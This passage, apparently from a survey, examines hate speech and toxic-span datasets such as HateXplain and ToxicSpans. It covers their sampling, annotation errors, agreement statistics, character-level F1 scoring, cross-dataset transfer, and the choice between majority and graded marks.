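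In HateXplain, the three most common content words in the rationales for hate speech are a slur for Black people, a slur for Jews and "moslems". Mathew and colleagues found these three words in 30% of hateful posts. For offensive posts, the top three are "retarded", "bitch" and "white", found in 47% of posts. A program that highlighted only these six words would often match part of what people marked while ignoring the rest of the sentence. A good match with HateXplain's rationales is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can locate abuse phrased in ordinary words.

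Two of the six, "moslems" and "white", name groups. Harmless posts use such words too, so training on the marks could lead a classifier to treat the name itself as a sign of hate speech.

*Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) still considers keyword sampling a good way to find harmless uses of offensive words, which a classifier also needs to see, provided the collectors include enough implicit abuse. HateXplain has such harmless uses because its 7,814 normal posts came from the same keyword search, so a classifier that flags every listed word will do badly on them. However, Mathew and colleagues describe no step for adding implicit abuse. One alternative that *Hidden behind the obvious* gives is to sample from whole communities, such as forums, without a keyword filter.

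Keyword sampling also makes abuse look far more common than it is. Workers judged 47% of HateXplain's Gab posts hateful, but the 45-term list had matched fewer than 1% of all posts on the site. A classifier's precision would therefore be much lower on a live site than on HateXplain.

### Harmless posts have no marks

Annotators didn't mark any words in the normal posts, so Mathew and colleagues set the classifier's target for those posts by spreading the weight evenly over the words. If "No immigrant deserves to die" were in the dataset and labeled "normal", each of its five words would get a weight of 0.2. "No" would count as much as "die", even though removing "No" would turn the sentence into a call for violence.

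Thousands of normal posts contain a word from the lists the researchers used to find posts, and at least two workers judged each one acceptable. Perhaps the poster was quoting someone, joking with a friend, or using a slur that members of the group have reclaimed. The label records the workers' decision, but no marks show which words led to it. This is a real loss because, although a classifier can still learn some of these patterns from the labels alone, researchers can't check whether it relies on the same words as people do when it labels a post normal.

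Eilertsen and colleagues drop the even weights and train on marks only for offensive and hateful posts. This removes a misleading target, but the other posts still lack annotators' reasons. Newer datasets don't necessarily fill that gap. *X-MuTeST* (2026), for example, which covers Hindi, Telugu and English, gives every token in a non-hateful post a zero.

### Posts without their authors

The annotators saw only the text of each post, without the user's profile, gender or posting history, any of which might change how a reader takes a slur. Mathew and colleagues list this missing context among the limitations of their work.

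Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, examined how much the missing context matters. The workers had disagreed on 350 tweets in the test set, of which 76 were still accessible. Three of the researchers read each of the 76 together with two other tweets by the same user and labelled it again. One tweet used a racial slur to describe who could come to an event, but in another tweet the same user wrote "we as a black community", which suggests that the user belonged to the group the slur refers to. The researchers concluded that 37 of the 76 original labels (48.7%) were wrong.

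This figure is weak evidence about HateXplain as a whole, because the sample is small and consists entirely of disputed tweets. It may also reveal little about the effect of context, because the researchers switched to the United Nations definition of hate speech as well, which could change a label regardless of the extra tweets. In their test of language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, working from the new definitions, matched the new labels on 50 of the 76 tweets when it saw all three tweets by the user, and on 48 when it saw only the original. It matched the old labels on only 35. The change of definition seems to have had more effect than the added context, at least for the model.

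### How far the labels can be trusted

The workers often disagreed despite having the same instructions. Mathew and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 for the labels, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. They note that this is higher than in other hate speech datasets. Muscato and colleagues give a slightly lower figure, 0.42.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the three annotators disagreed on the label for 48.7% of the training posts. They stress the line between hate speech and offensive language, and 405 of the 950 disputed test posts had votes for only those two labels. But at least one annotator had called the post normal in the other 545, so annotators disagreed more often about whether a post was abusive at all.

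Muhumuza and colleagues also compared the words marked by pairs of annotators in which one had labeled the post hate speech and the other offensive. In 58% of these pairs, the words both had marked made up more than half of all the words either had marked. They take this as a sign that the annotators read the post the same way but disagreed about where offensive language becomes hate speech, which seems plausible. But this assumes that annotators marked the reasons for their own votes. If they were all marking words to justify the majority's label, the task itself would produce some of the overlap.

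Eilertsen and colleagues challenged the labels more directly. They had trained a classifier to give more weight to the words that people marked, and its predictions differed from the official labels on 597 of the 1,922 test posts. Many of these apparent errors seemed correct to them. Two researchers experienced in hate speech detection then reviewed the posts independently and identified 335 of the 597 (56%) as problem cases. Some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group, some labelled hate speech had no clear target, and some similar posts were labelled differently, as offensive or as hate speech.

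If the reviewers were right about all 335, at least 17% of the test set has a doubtful label. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 1,325 posts on which the classifier and the label agreed, and both may be wrong on some of them. Small differences between classifiers on HateXplain are therefore hard to interpret, since a lead of one or two percentage points could easily come from guessing the workers' habits better.

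The review cannot give an error rate for the whole dataset, because Eilertsen and colleagues chose posts where their own classifier disagreed with the dataset's label, and doubtful labels are bound to be more common among those. They did not review a comparison group of posts where the classifier and the label agreed, so we don't know how many of those the same two reviewers would have found problematic. They also don't report how often the reviewers agreed with each other, or mention hiding the original labels from them. They accept that some of the cases may be legitimate disagreements rather than errors.

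Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier on the same kind of model, BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for such tasks. It correctly classified 80% of the posts on which the workers had agreed unanimously and 58% of the others, which implies that about 400 of its roughly 590 errors were on posts that had divided the workers. If Eilertsen's classifier made errors in a similar pattern, two new readers would naturally have sided against the majority in many cases, as one of the original three workers had done.

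Eilertsen and colleagues also rescored their classifier without the 335 posts, and accuracy rose from 0.696 to 0.814. Most of that rise comes from removing errors from the count. Removing any 335 errors and no correct answers would change 1,325 out of 1,922 (69%) to 1,325 out of 1,587 (83%). A fairer test would have several people relabel a random sample of the test set without seeing the old labels or the classifier's answers.

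The review examined labels, but a wrong label also affects the marks. A hateful post that most annotators called normal has no marked words, and a harmless post that most called hateful has marks supporting the wrong label. Both problems affect research that uses the marks as a standard for highlights.

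## ToxicSpans: news comments with the toxic words marked

ToxicSpans was the first English dataset to record which words make a comment toxic. It covers all kinds of toxicity, not just hate speech, and its comments come from news sites. Nobody searched for them by keyword, so some contain no slur or swear word, like the complaint about Portlanders. The dataset has two releases, which differ greatly in how many comments have marked words.

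### From a comment archive to marked words

Civil Comments, a start-up that provided comment sections for news publishers, launched in 2015. Many publications were closing their comment sections because moderation had become too much work, so the company had commenters review and flag one another's posts instead. It shut down in 2017, citing the finances of the publishing industry. Its founders and researchers from Jigsaw then published more than two million of the comments. Paid raters labelled these for toxicity, and a majority of at least three raters called about 30,000 of them toxic.

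In *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) had new annotators mark words in about a third of these toxic comments. They needed the data for a competition at SemEval, an annual event where research teams test their language software on the same tasks.

The instructions told annotators that a majority had already judged each comment toxic, and asked "what parts of the comments are responsible for this". Annotators could highlight any number of parts, of any length. If they thought the comment wasn't toxic after all, or that it was toxic as a whole, they ticked the box for that case and highlighted nothing.

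Annotators assigned each highlight one of five types: insult, threat, identity-based attack, profanity or obscenity, and other toxicity. The researchers asked for a type mainly to make annotators think about what they were marking, and merged the five types into one before running the competition.

The researchers combine the marks by including a character in the gold span if more than half of the annotators marked it. Suppose that for "You are a complete idiot", Ana marks "complete idiot", Ben marks "idiot" and Carla ticks "not toxic". Two of the three annotators marked the letters of "idiot", so they are in the gold span. Only Ana marked "complete", so it is left out.

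Pavlopoulos and colleagues, who described the second release in 2022, report that marking words costs roughly three times as much as labelling whole comments. They paid $21,089 for 59,486 judgements. Annotators had to get at least 70% of a set of quiz questions right. The largest groups of annotators came from Venezuela and the United States, although many of the comments are arguments about American or Canadian politics and use local slang.

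### Two releases with different gold spans

The 2021 competition release has 10,629 comments, split into 690 for trial runs, 7,939 for training and 2,000 for the final test. The 2022 release has 11,035, including a few duplicates.

| | 2021, training | 2021, test | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 7,939 | 2,000 | 11,035 |
| Annotators per comment, as reported | 2 to 7 | 3 to 7 | 3 |
| Comments with no gold span | 485 (6%) | 394 (20%) | about 5,000 (45%) |
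| Gold spans per comment | 1.39 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Average length of a gold span, in characters | 13.1 | 7.9 | 7.0 |

The count of 485 comes from *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), a competition entry that also reports 43 empty gold sets among the 690 trial comments. The test figure follows from the 19.7% that Hoang, Nguyen and Nguyen (2021) calculated in *UIT-E10dot3 at SemEval-2021 Task 5*.

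Even within the first release, the training and test comments differ. Of the 2,000 test comments, 394 have no gold span. A random split of one pool would have left about 120, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Paraschiv, Cercel and Dascalu (2021), in *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, looked up the original toxicity scores and found almost the same average in both sets (0.843 and 0.844), so the test comments aren't milder on average. The organisers may have annotated the two sets in separate rounds, since SemEval's *Task description* lists the training data as ready in October 2020 and the test data in December.

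The increase to 5,000 empty gold sets is harder to explain. The first release had about 920 of them, and the 2022 release has only 406 more comments. If the second release includes all the competition comments, then roughly 3,700 of those must have lost their gold spans between releases, even if all 406 additional comments had none. Pavlopoulos and colleagues attribute empty sets to disagreement and to toxicity without toxic words, but both reasons apply equally to the first release.

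A copy of the data on Hugging Face suggests that the calculation may be wrong. The copy appears to be the 2022 release, since its shortest and longest comments are the same lengths as those in the 2022 paper. In one comment, which begins with a string of insults about Donald Trump, one of the three annotators marked the first 83 characters and another marked the first 139. The first 83 should therefore be gold under the majority rule, but the copy gives each of them a score of one third, and the gold set is empty. In another comment, two annotators marked "stupidity" and the third marked "your stupidity", so "stupidity" should have a score of 1, but the copy gives it two thirds.

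In both cases, annotators' votes seem to have been added together only when they marked exactly the same text. In the example above, Ana's "complete idiot" and Ben's "idiot" would then be two spans with one vote each, and the gold set would be empty. This would also explain why gold spans are shorter and fewer in 2022, because people are more likely to agree exactly on a single word than on a phrase.

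However, this inference rests on a few rows of a third-party copy, and there is another possible explanation. To check agreement, Pavlopoulos and colleagues had five annotators mark each of 87 comments, and most annotators found the comment toxic in only 51 cases, leaving 36 (41%) without a toxic majority. If the annotators of the full dataset were as doubtful, their "not toxic" votes could account for most of the empty sets. That would not explain why the first release had so few empty sets, unless its annotators were much readier to mark something. The 2022 release includes every annotator's marks, so researchers could settle the question by recounting the votes.

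The number of annotators per comment is also uncertain. The copy lists between three and seven. A total of 59,486 judgements for 11,035 comments would average about 5.4 each, but that total may include quiz answers and discarded work. The figure of three in the 2022 paper may be a minimum.

### What an empty gold set can mean

Even if the votes are counted correctly, an empty gold set doesn't show why no words are marked. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023) mentions the same two reasons, disagreement and the lack of particular toxic words. Annotators may also have ticked a box to indicate that the comment wasn't toxic, or that all of it was.

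These last two are opposite judgements, but both leave the comment without marks. The 2022 release records which box each annotator ticked, so a researcher can tell the two judgements apart, though not from the gold spans alone.

Some examples, such as the Portlanders comment, are easy to interpret. "Not if they shoot you first..." has no gold span in the training data, and annotators may have found nothing wrong with it. But "They are silver spoon parasites" has none either, nor does "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove" in the test set, though both contain obvious insults. Perhaps the annotators marked different stretches, such as "trash" and "despicable piece of trash", and no character reached a majority.

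In the 2022 release, "Or maybe we should place a tax on stupid ideas like yours" has an empty gold set, although "stupid" is one of the most frequently marked words in the data. A program trained on the gold spans is therefore given the same word as toxic in hundreds of comments and as harmless in this one. The spans don't show whether the annotators saw a real difference or just failed to agree.

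### Scoring a highlight character by character

The competition scored software with F1, calculated on characters instead of comments. If $S$ is the set of characters that a program marks and $G$ the gold set, then precision $P$ and recall $R$ are

$$P = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}, \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|},$$

and F1 is their harmonic mean, as before. One test comment reads "Youre an idiot." Counting from zero and including spaces, its gold span is characters 9 to 13, the word "idiot". A program that marks "an idiot" has marked 8 characters, of which 5 are gold. Its precision is 5/8, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.77.

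| Program marks | Characters marked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "an idiot" | 8 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.77 |
| The whole comment | 15 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "Youre" | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A moderator would hardly care whether "an" was highlighted, but the mismatch lowers the program's score by almost a quarter. The loss is smaller for longer spans. If the gold span is "piece of crap" and the program marks only "piece" and "crap", it finds 9 of the 13 characters and scores 0.82. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that many programs in the competition left out little words like "of".

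*ToxiTrace* (2026), which finds toxic spans in Chinese text, still reports character F1, alongside a more forgiving measure that counts a prediction as correct if its overlap with the gold span exceeds 50%. For example, if the gold span were "idiot", a prediction of "an idiot" would count as correct.

The formula doesn't work for a comment with an empty gold set, because calculating recall would mean dividing by zero. The organisers therefore gave a program 1 for such a comment if it marked nothing, and 0 if it marked even one character. The final score was the average over all comments.

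The rule makes the final score depend heavily on the number of empty gold sets. A program that never marked anything would score about 0.20 on the 2021 test set, more than the 0.12 for random marks. On the 2022 release, it would score about 0.45. A program that looks up words marked in the training comments scores slightly lower, at 0.41, though it would be far more useful to a moderator.

Paraschiv and colleagues found that their program had marked text in about three quarters of the test comments with empty gold sets (295 comments). Their overall score was 0.657. It would have been about 0.80 if the program had marked nothing in those comments and its other output had stayed the same.

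Deciding whether to mark anything matters even more on the 2022 release. Pavlopoulos and colleagues examined the errors of their best program on 1,001 comments. It marked nothing in 217 comments that had gold spans, and marked something in 173 that had none. All 390 comments score zero. It found only part of what annotators had marked, or marked too much, in just 28 comments. Nearly all of its lost points therefore come from misjudging whether a comment has a toxic span, rather than from misplacing the span. If many of the empty sets result from a counting error, some of those zeros are due to mistakes in the dataset rather than in the program.

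### Faulty marks and common insults

Teams in the competition found mistakes in the gold spans when they compared them with their programs' output. Pavlopoulos and colleagues sort these mistakes into three kinds: toxic words that annotators missed, harmless words that they marked, and words that they marked in one place but not another in the same comment. Some participants also noticed bias in how annotators marked racial and ethnic terms.

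Salemi, Sabri and colleagues (2021), in *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, give examples of odd gold spans. In "except for one thing they are liars they only care about being thugs", the gold span is "r one th", while "liars" and "thugs" are unmarked. In a comment about bears and gun owners, the gold span is "harm", while a misspelt obscenity is unmarked. They say such cases aren't extremely common. They also print these comments without most of the punctuation, so cleaning the text, rather than the annotators, may have shifted some of the spans.

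In one comment that Hoang and colleagues reproduce, the gold span is "He might fire you to the moon", but the insult, "you already have a head full of cheese", is unmarked. Another gold span is "damned" in "Pretty damned eloquent", which is a compliment unless the writer was being sarcastic. Hoang and colleagues also counted 228 comments in the training and test sets where the gold spans cover at least 95% of the text, or close to it, even though annotators had a box to tick for such comments.

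Later researchers found the same problems. *You Only Prompt Once* (2023), which tested whether language models could find toxic spans, describes a gold span that includes harmless text around the word "cowards". The model marked only "cowards", so it lost points for an arguably better answer. Nobody has published an error rate for the gold spans as a whole, because these examples all come from researchers checking their own programs' mistakes.

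More than 6,000 of the 7,939 training comments contain words marked as an insult. Most gold spans in the training set are single words, and the most common, such as "stupid" and "idiot", each occur hundreds of times. Phrases like "white trash" and "mentally ill" are much rarer. A program can therefore do well by learning a short list of words. In the competition, a word list taken from the training spans scored 0.65, and the winner scored 0.71.

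Longer spans depend more on context and are harder to find, but they are too rare to affect the average much. A good score on ToxicSpans mostly shows that a program can find common insults, much as a good match with HateXplain may show only that it can find slurs and group names. The words marked in the two datasets have little in common. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues looked up words from HateXplain's rationales in ToxicSpans comments, the method scored 0.11, barely better than marking words at random (0.07).

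ToxicSpans also has no comments that the original raters considered harmless, so it contains few friendly or neutral uses of "stupid". Pavlopoulos and colleagues assumed that another classifier would first pick out the toxic comments and that the span program would only explain them. If that classifier wrongly flags "I felt so stupid when I burnt the lasagne", the span program will probably highlight "stupid" and make the mistake look justified. The researchers also offer larger versions of the dataset, with harmless comments added, for training software on both tasks.

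### Do polite rewrites still contain toxic words?

Pavlopoulos and colleagues also used the data to test software that rewrites toxic comments politely, so that a site could suggest a civil version to the commenter. The usual test is to run a toxicity classifier on the rewrite. With the marked spans, researchers can check whether the rewrite changed the words that made the comment toxic.

They compared two programs built on the same language model. One was trained on about 90,000 toxic and 5.7 million civil comments, with no toxic comment paired with a polite version. The other was trained on 2,222 such pairs, written by people. The table below gives the results for ToxicSpans comments, and its first three rows count only comments with at least one gold span.

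| | Learned without pairs | Learned from pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier finds the rewrite non-toxic | 92.5% | 63.7% |
| Rewrite changes every toxic span, at least partly | 96.9% | 62.0% |
| Both | 92.0% | 54.7% |
| Similarity in meaning to the original (1 = identical) | 0.35 | 0.82 |

The first program does much better in every row except the last. It removes nearly all the toxic words, but often by generating a different comment. The second keeps the meaning but leaves at least one toxic span unchanged in 38% of comments. In another 7%, it changes every span but the classifier still labels the result toxic, which can happen when one insult replaces another.

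The researchers then checked rewrites by people, using 2,778 pairs of toxic comments and polite versions from another project. The toxic comments had no marked spans, so they ran their best span program on them, and it marked something in 1,354. In all but six of those, the person had changed every marked span. In one of the six, the person had turned "he's not that stupid" into "he's not stupid", which is milder even though the marked word is still there.

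The program found no toxic words in the other 1,424 originals. A toxicity classifier gave them a lower average score (0.80, compared with 0.94), as one would expect if their toxicity was less explicit. But the program probably missed toxic words in some of them, as it did in more than a fifth of the comments in its error analysis. The human writers' near-perfect record therefore applies only to the toxic words that the program could find.

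Finally, the researchers ran the program on the polite versions, and it marked toxic spans in 93 of them. Some were still rude. One writer had only deleted "freaking" from "how freaking narcissistic do you have to be?" Others were false alarms. For example, one writer changed "total garbage" to "totally useless", and the program marked "useless". Pavlopoulos and colleagues don't say how many of the 93 were of each kind, so 93 is not a reliable count of failed rewrites.

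## Other English datasets, and how far annotators agree on the words

At least five other English datasets contain marked words. Two of them, PLEAD and the Contextual Abuse Dataset (CAD), have marks on harmless posts, unlike HateXplain and ToxicSpans.

### Five more datasets

In the PLEAD dataset, Calabrese and colleagues marked roles such as target and dehumanising comparison. Its 3,535 posts, which never appeared on a platform, come from an earlier project in which people wrote hateful and harmless sentences to fool a hate speech classifier, so they are harder than ordinary posts. Three crowdworkers marked each post. For the 2,635 hateful posts, the crowdworkers already knew which rule the post broke and which group it targeted, and only had to find the words for each role.

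Most of the 900 harmless posts in PLEAD closely resemble hate speech, but they either lack one required role or quote a hateful opinion to reject it. Annotators marked 836 targets and 378 derogatory opinions in these posts, along with 40 phrases in which the writer rejects the hateful view. Researchers can use these phrases to check whether a program detects rejections such as "It's nonsense to say that", although 40 examples are very few.

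*Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) presents a larger dataset of 26,550 titles, posts and comments from 16 Reddit communities where the researchers expected a good deal of abuse. They avoided keyword searches, which can skew a dataset towards particular topics and authors. Annotators highlighted abuse, counter-speech and slurs used without hatred. They read each conversation from the start, so they knew what a comment was replying to. People on Reddit used "Orange man bad", for example, to mock Donald Trump's critics, though out of context it looks like an insult to him.

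In *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) built a small test set for software that highlights personal attacks. Forty undergraduates marked the attacks in 1,089 comments by Wikipedia editors, with about four students reading each comment. They tended to mark whole phrases. In one sentence that began "Get a job" and ended with an insult, the majority marked everything, although the last word or two might have been enough.

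*ToxiSpanSE* (Sarker, Sultana and colleagues, 2023) covers code review, in which programmers comment on one another's work before it enters a project. The researchers started with 19,651 comments that already had labels. Two of the team marked words in the 3,757 toxic comments and assumed that the rest contained nothing to mark. They applied a strict standard, marking "screwed up" and "ugly" in a remark about formatting even though neither was aimed at a person.

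The newest of the five is the English part of *X-MuTeST*, with 6,334 tweets from two hate speech competitions. Three annotators marked the words that made a tweet hateful, 3.8 words on average.

The table sets these beside the two main datasets. Kappa, like alpha, is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance.

| Dataset | Source and size | What annotators marked | Annotators per post | Agreement on the marks | Licence |
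|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab | Words that justify a hateful or offensive label | 3 | Alpha 0.49 | Check repository |
| ToxicSpans | 11,035 comments on news sites | Toxic words | 3 or more | Kappa 0.48 | CC0 |
| PLEAD | 3,535 posts written to fool a classifier | Phrases with roles | 3 | Overlap of 44% to 82% in hateful posts, depending on the role | Check repository |
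| CAD | 26,550 Reddit entries | Abuse, counter-speech, slurs used without hatred | 2, then a group discussion | Settled by discussion | CC BY 4.0 |
| Carton and colleagues | 1,089 Wikipedia comments | Personal attacks | About 4 | Alpha 0.41 | Check with the researchers |
| ToxiSpanSE | 19,651 code-review comments, 3,757 with marks | Toxic words | 2 | Alpha 0.81 | Check repository |
| X-MuTeST, English part | 6,334 tweets | Words that justify a hateful label | 3 | Kappa 0.85, after retraining | Check repository |

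ToxicSpans is released under CC0, which lets anyone use it for any purpose. According to Papers With Code 2's *CAD* page, CAD is licensed under CC BY 4.0, which requires users to credit its makers.

### What the agreement figures measure

Suppose Ana and Ben read "My neighbour is a complete idiot and a bad cook". Ana marks "complete idiot" and Ben marks "idiot", so they agree on nine of the ten words. But most words in most comments are harmless, so two people who marked a word or two at random would also agree on most of the words.

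Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Ana marked 20% of the words and Ben 10%. If they had chosen at random, both would mark a given word 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.1) and both would skip it 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). They would therefore agree on 74% of words by luck. Kappa is the share of the remaining 26% that they achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.62,$$

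where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead. Ana and Ben made 20 decisions between them, 3 to mark a word and 17 to skip one. Two decisions drawn at random from the 20 would differ with probability 2 × (3/20) × (17/19), or 0.27. Their actual decisions differed on one word in ten, so

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e} = 1 - \frac{0.10}{0.27} \approx 0.63,$$

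where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha also works with more than two annotators and with missing answers.

Sarker and colleagues chose alpha because they considered kappa unsuitable for spans that partly overlap. But when the calculation treats each word as a separate decision, the two measures give almost the same result, as they do here. So the choice of alpha doesn't explain why ToxiSpanSE's figure is so much higher than ToxicSpans's.

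Part of the gap may come from how the researchers combined comments. Pavlopoulos and colleagues calculated kappa for each ToxicSpans comment and averaged the results, whereas Sarker and colleagues calculated it once over all their comments, joined into one list of 84,951 words. For example, Ana and Ben might annotate two ten-word comments. Both mark only "idiot" in the first, while Ana marks one word in the second and Ben marks none. Kappa is 1 for the first comment and 0 for the second, an average of 0.50, but it is 0.64 when calculated over all 20 words together.

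Kappa is 0 whenever one annotator marks something and the other marks nothing, however short the marked span is. This lowers average kappa for ToxicSpans, whose annotators often disagreed about whether a comment was toxic at all. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues checked agreement on 87 comments, character-level kappa averaged 0.65 for the 31 that all five annotators found toxic, 0.55 for the 51 that most of them found toxic, and 0.48 for all 87. The 0.65 comes closest to measuring agreement on the words themselves, though comments that everyone finds toxic probably contain the plainest insults.

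The 0.48 seems to include some agreement on marking nothing. The averages imply a mean kappa of about 0.38 for the 36 comments that most annotators did not find toxic. At most two of the five annotators can have marked words in each of these comments, so each has at most one pair in which both people marked something. Without the pairs in which neither person marked a word, the mean could be no higher than 0.14, even if that one pair always agreed perfectly. Kappa is undefined for pairs who marked nothing, so the researchers apparently counted them as full agreement.

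Calabrese and colleagues rejected kappa for PLEAD, partly because the many unmarked words would inflate it. Unmarked words inflate simple agreement more than kappa. If Ana and Ben's comment had 90 more harmless words, simple agreement would rise from 0.90 to 0.99, but kappa only from 0.62 to 0.66. Their other objection, that annotators choose phrases and not single words, is stronger. Instead of kappa, they divided the length of the longest sequence shared by two annotators' spans by the length of the longer span. Counted in words, "idiot" and "complete idiot" would score 0.5.

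By this measure, annotators of hateful posts agreed best on the protected characteristic (76% to 82%) and much less on the derogatory opinion (46%). In a post attacking homosexuality, some marked "means the end of the family" and others "legalizing pedophilia". Both are derogatory opinions, but their overlap is zero. An expert who reviewed half the annotations accepted 93.5% of the marked opinions in posts that broke the rule on derogation. Accepting someone else's choice is easier than making the same choice independently, but the result suggests that much of the disagreement in PLEAD is between equally good answers.

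Training and discussion can also raise agreement. Agreement among the annotators of *X-MuTeST* was 61% to 80% at first. The researchers then gave them more guidance and had them mark the data again, after which kappa was 0.85 for English. Sarker and colleagues followed detailed rules from the start and still differed at least partly on 928 of their 3,757 comments. The figures for these two datasets show that a small trained team can apply a rule consistently, but not that readers in general would pick the same words.

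For HateXplain, Muscato and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 for the marks and 0.42 for the labels. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers yes-or-no decisions on words and the second a choice among three labels for a whole post. The average overlap between annotators was 0.35, so if two people marked 20 different words between them, both would typically have marked about 7 of those words.

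Disagreement on this scale limits how high we can expect a program to score. When Carton and colleagues compared each student with the majority of the others, the students' average F1 on words was 0.55. Carton and colleagues' best program reached 0.53, so a score that looks mediocre may be about as good as a person's.

### Can one dataset stand in for another?

Researchers often have marked words for one kind of text and want to highlight words in another, but a simple word list transfers badly. A list built from HateXplain scored an F1 of 10.6 out of 100 on ToxicSpans, compared with 7.3 for random marking and 41.0 for a list built from ToxicSpans itself. Pavlopoulos and colleagues attribute the gap to toxicity being broader than hate speech.

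That explanation doesn't fit their other figures very well. If hate speech were too narrow a category, the HateXplain list should miss many more toxic words than the ToxicSpans list, but its recall was similar, at 43.7% compared with 48.7%. The lists differed much more in precision, which was 7.1% for HateXplain and 39.1% for ToxicSpans. The HateXplain list marked far too much because it contained every word that occurred inside a rationale, presumably including "are" and "the".

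Schouten and colleagues built more selective lists, keeping a word only if annotators had marked it in a large enough share of its appearances. They also trained BERT on each dataset and tried four ready-made lists of abusive words. The table shows F1 on toxic posts, using the 2021 release of ToxicSpans.

| Method | Tested on HateXplain | Tested on ToxicSpans |
|---|---|---|
| Word list from the same dataset | 64.7 | 59.8 |
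| Word list from the other dataset | 24.6 | 13.6 |
| BERT trained on the same dataset | 74.9 | 64.4 |
| BERT trained on the other dataset | 42.7 | 25.7 |
| Best ready-made word list | 47.4 | 46.1 |

A selective list from HateXplain marks too little, the opposite fault from the broad list. It matched only 9% of what annotators had marked in ToxicSpans, probably because the slurs that dominate HateXplain are rare on news sites. It scored 13.6, worse than the 19.7 for marking nothing.

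BERT's score fell by 43% when it was trained on ToxicSpans and tested on HateXplain, and by 60% in the other direction. In both cases a ready-made word list that had not been fitted to either dataset did better. Highlighting group names accounted for only about 2% of the errors that a program trained on HateXplain made on news comments, even though HateXplain's annotators often marked those names. Missing an openly abusive word was much more common, at 32%.

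These tests assumed that someone had already picked out the toxic posts. Schouten and colleagues also used a classifier to pick them out, and it transferred badly too. With a classifier trained on HateXplain, the best ready-made list's score on toxic comments from ToxicSpans fell from 46.1 to 23.4, little more than the score for marking nothing. The classifier had evidently missed most of the toxic comments, so the program never searched them for toxic words.

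The scores probably understate how useful the highlights would be to a reader. When Schouten and colleagues examined 450 errors, they found doubtful gold spans in 41% of the HateXplain errors and 24% of the ToxicSpans errors. BERT was the only language model they tested, and newer ones may transfer better, but a better model can't remove the differences in what annotators were asked to do.

The sentence "Artists are parasites" shows how large those differences are. PLEAD's policy allows it, whereas CAD treats occupations as affiliations and counts attacks on them as abuse. A ToxicSpans annotator would probably mark "parasites" and ignore "Artists". Ordinary words also change meaning in code review. Sarker and colleagues note that general toxicity detectors make mistakes on "kill", "die" and "dead", which programmers use to talk about software. A program's score on one dataset is therefore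 a poor guide to how it would do on another.

### Majority marks or graded marks

When several annotators mark each post, researchers can keep only the words that most annotators marked, or record how many marked each word. The usual argument for a majority vote is that it removes noise. If one of three annotators misunderstands the task or lets the cursor slip, the other two outvote the mistake. Majority labels are also easy to use, since every word is either in the gold span or out of it.

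Muscato and colleagues argue that much of the variation reflects people's culture and experience rather than noise. In their example from HateXplain, a post calls supporters of illegal immigration "idiot liberal progressives". Two annotators labelled it hate speech and marked words such as "immigration" and "islamic". The third labelled it offensive and also marked "idiot". A majority vote discards "idiot", the plainest insult in the post, along with the reading of the post as mainly an insult to political opponents.

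Graded marks keep "idiot" with a weight of one third, but a slip of the cursor would get the same weight, so grading doesn't separate a considered minority view from a mistake. Averaging also loses the link between each annotator's label and their marks. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020), a review of 63 datasets, recommends publishing every annotator's answers as well as the final decision. Researchers can then choose their own rule, such as acting on a post if any annotator objected to it.

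Muscato and colleagues used two training methods to test whether graded marks produce better classifiers. One, from Eilertsen and colleagues, trains a classifier to give more weight to marked words while it learns the labels. The other, masked rationale prediction, trains a model to predict hidden parts of the marks before training it on the labels. The table gives results on HateXplain for majority marks and for the graded version with the best word overlap.

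| | Weighting marked words: majority | Weighting marked words: graded | Masked prediction: majority | Masked prediction: graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the majority label | 0.696 | 0.684 | 0.704 | 0.704 |
| Match with the spread of annotators' votes | 0.644 | 0.694 | 0.688 | 0.655 |
| Word overlap with human marks (F1) | 0.651 | 0.681 | 0.504 | 0.552 |
| Ranking of marked words above unmarked ones | 0.753 | 0.798 | 0.745 | 0.435 |

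The researchers conclude that softer representations generally do better. With the first method, the graded version beat the majority version on every measure except accuracy, where it was slightly worse. With masked prediction, grading improved the overlap but made the ranking much worse. On a Portuguese dataset whose annotators agreed more closely (an alpha of 0.62 for the marks), the graded version of the first method lowered word overlap from 0.745 to 0.655. Graded marks may help most where people disagree a lot, but two datasets are too few to establish that.

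The graded versions of the classifier learned from graded labels as well as graded marks, so the marks may not explain how well those versions matched the spread of votes. The way error was measured during training also mattered more than the choice between majority and graded marks. With the first method, two graded versions that measured error differently had word overlaps of 0.474 and 0.681. A classifier trained with randomly sampled words had the highest score (0.557) on a stricter measure of overlap, which casts doubt on what that measure can show.

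Each result also comes from a single training run with a fixed random seed. Calabrese and colleagues trained one ordinary classifier five times on PLEAD, changing only the seed, and its F1 ranged from 79.0 to 80.7. Differences of about a point in Muscato's accuracy figures could easily be due to chance.

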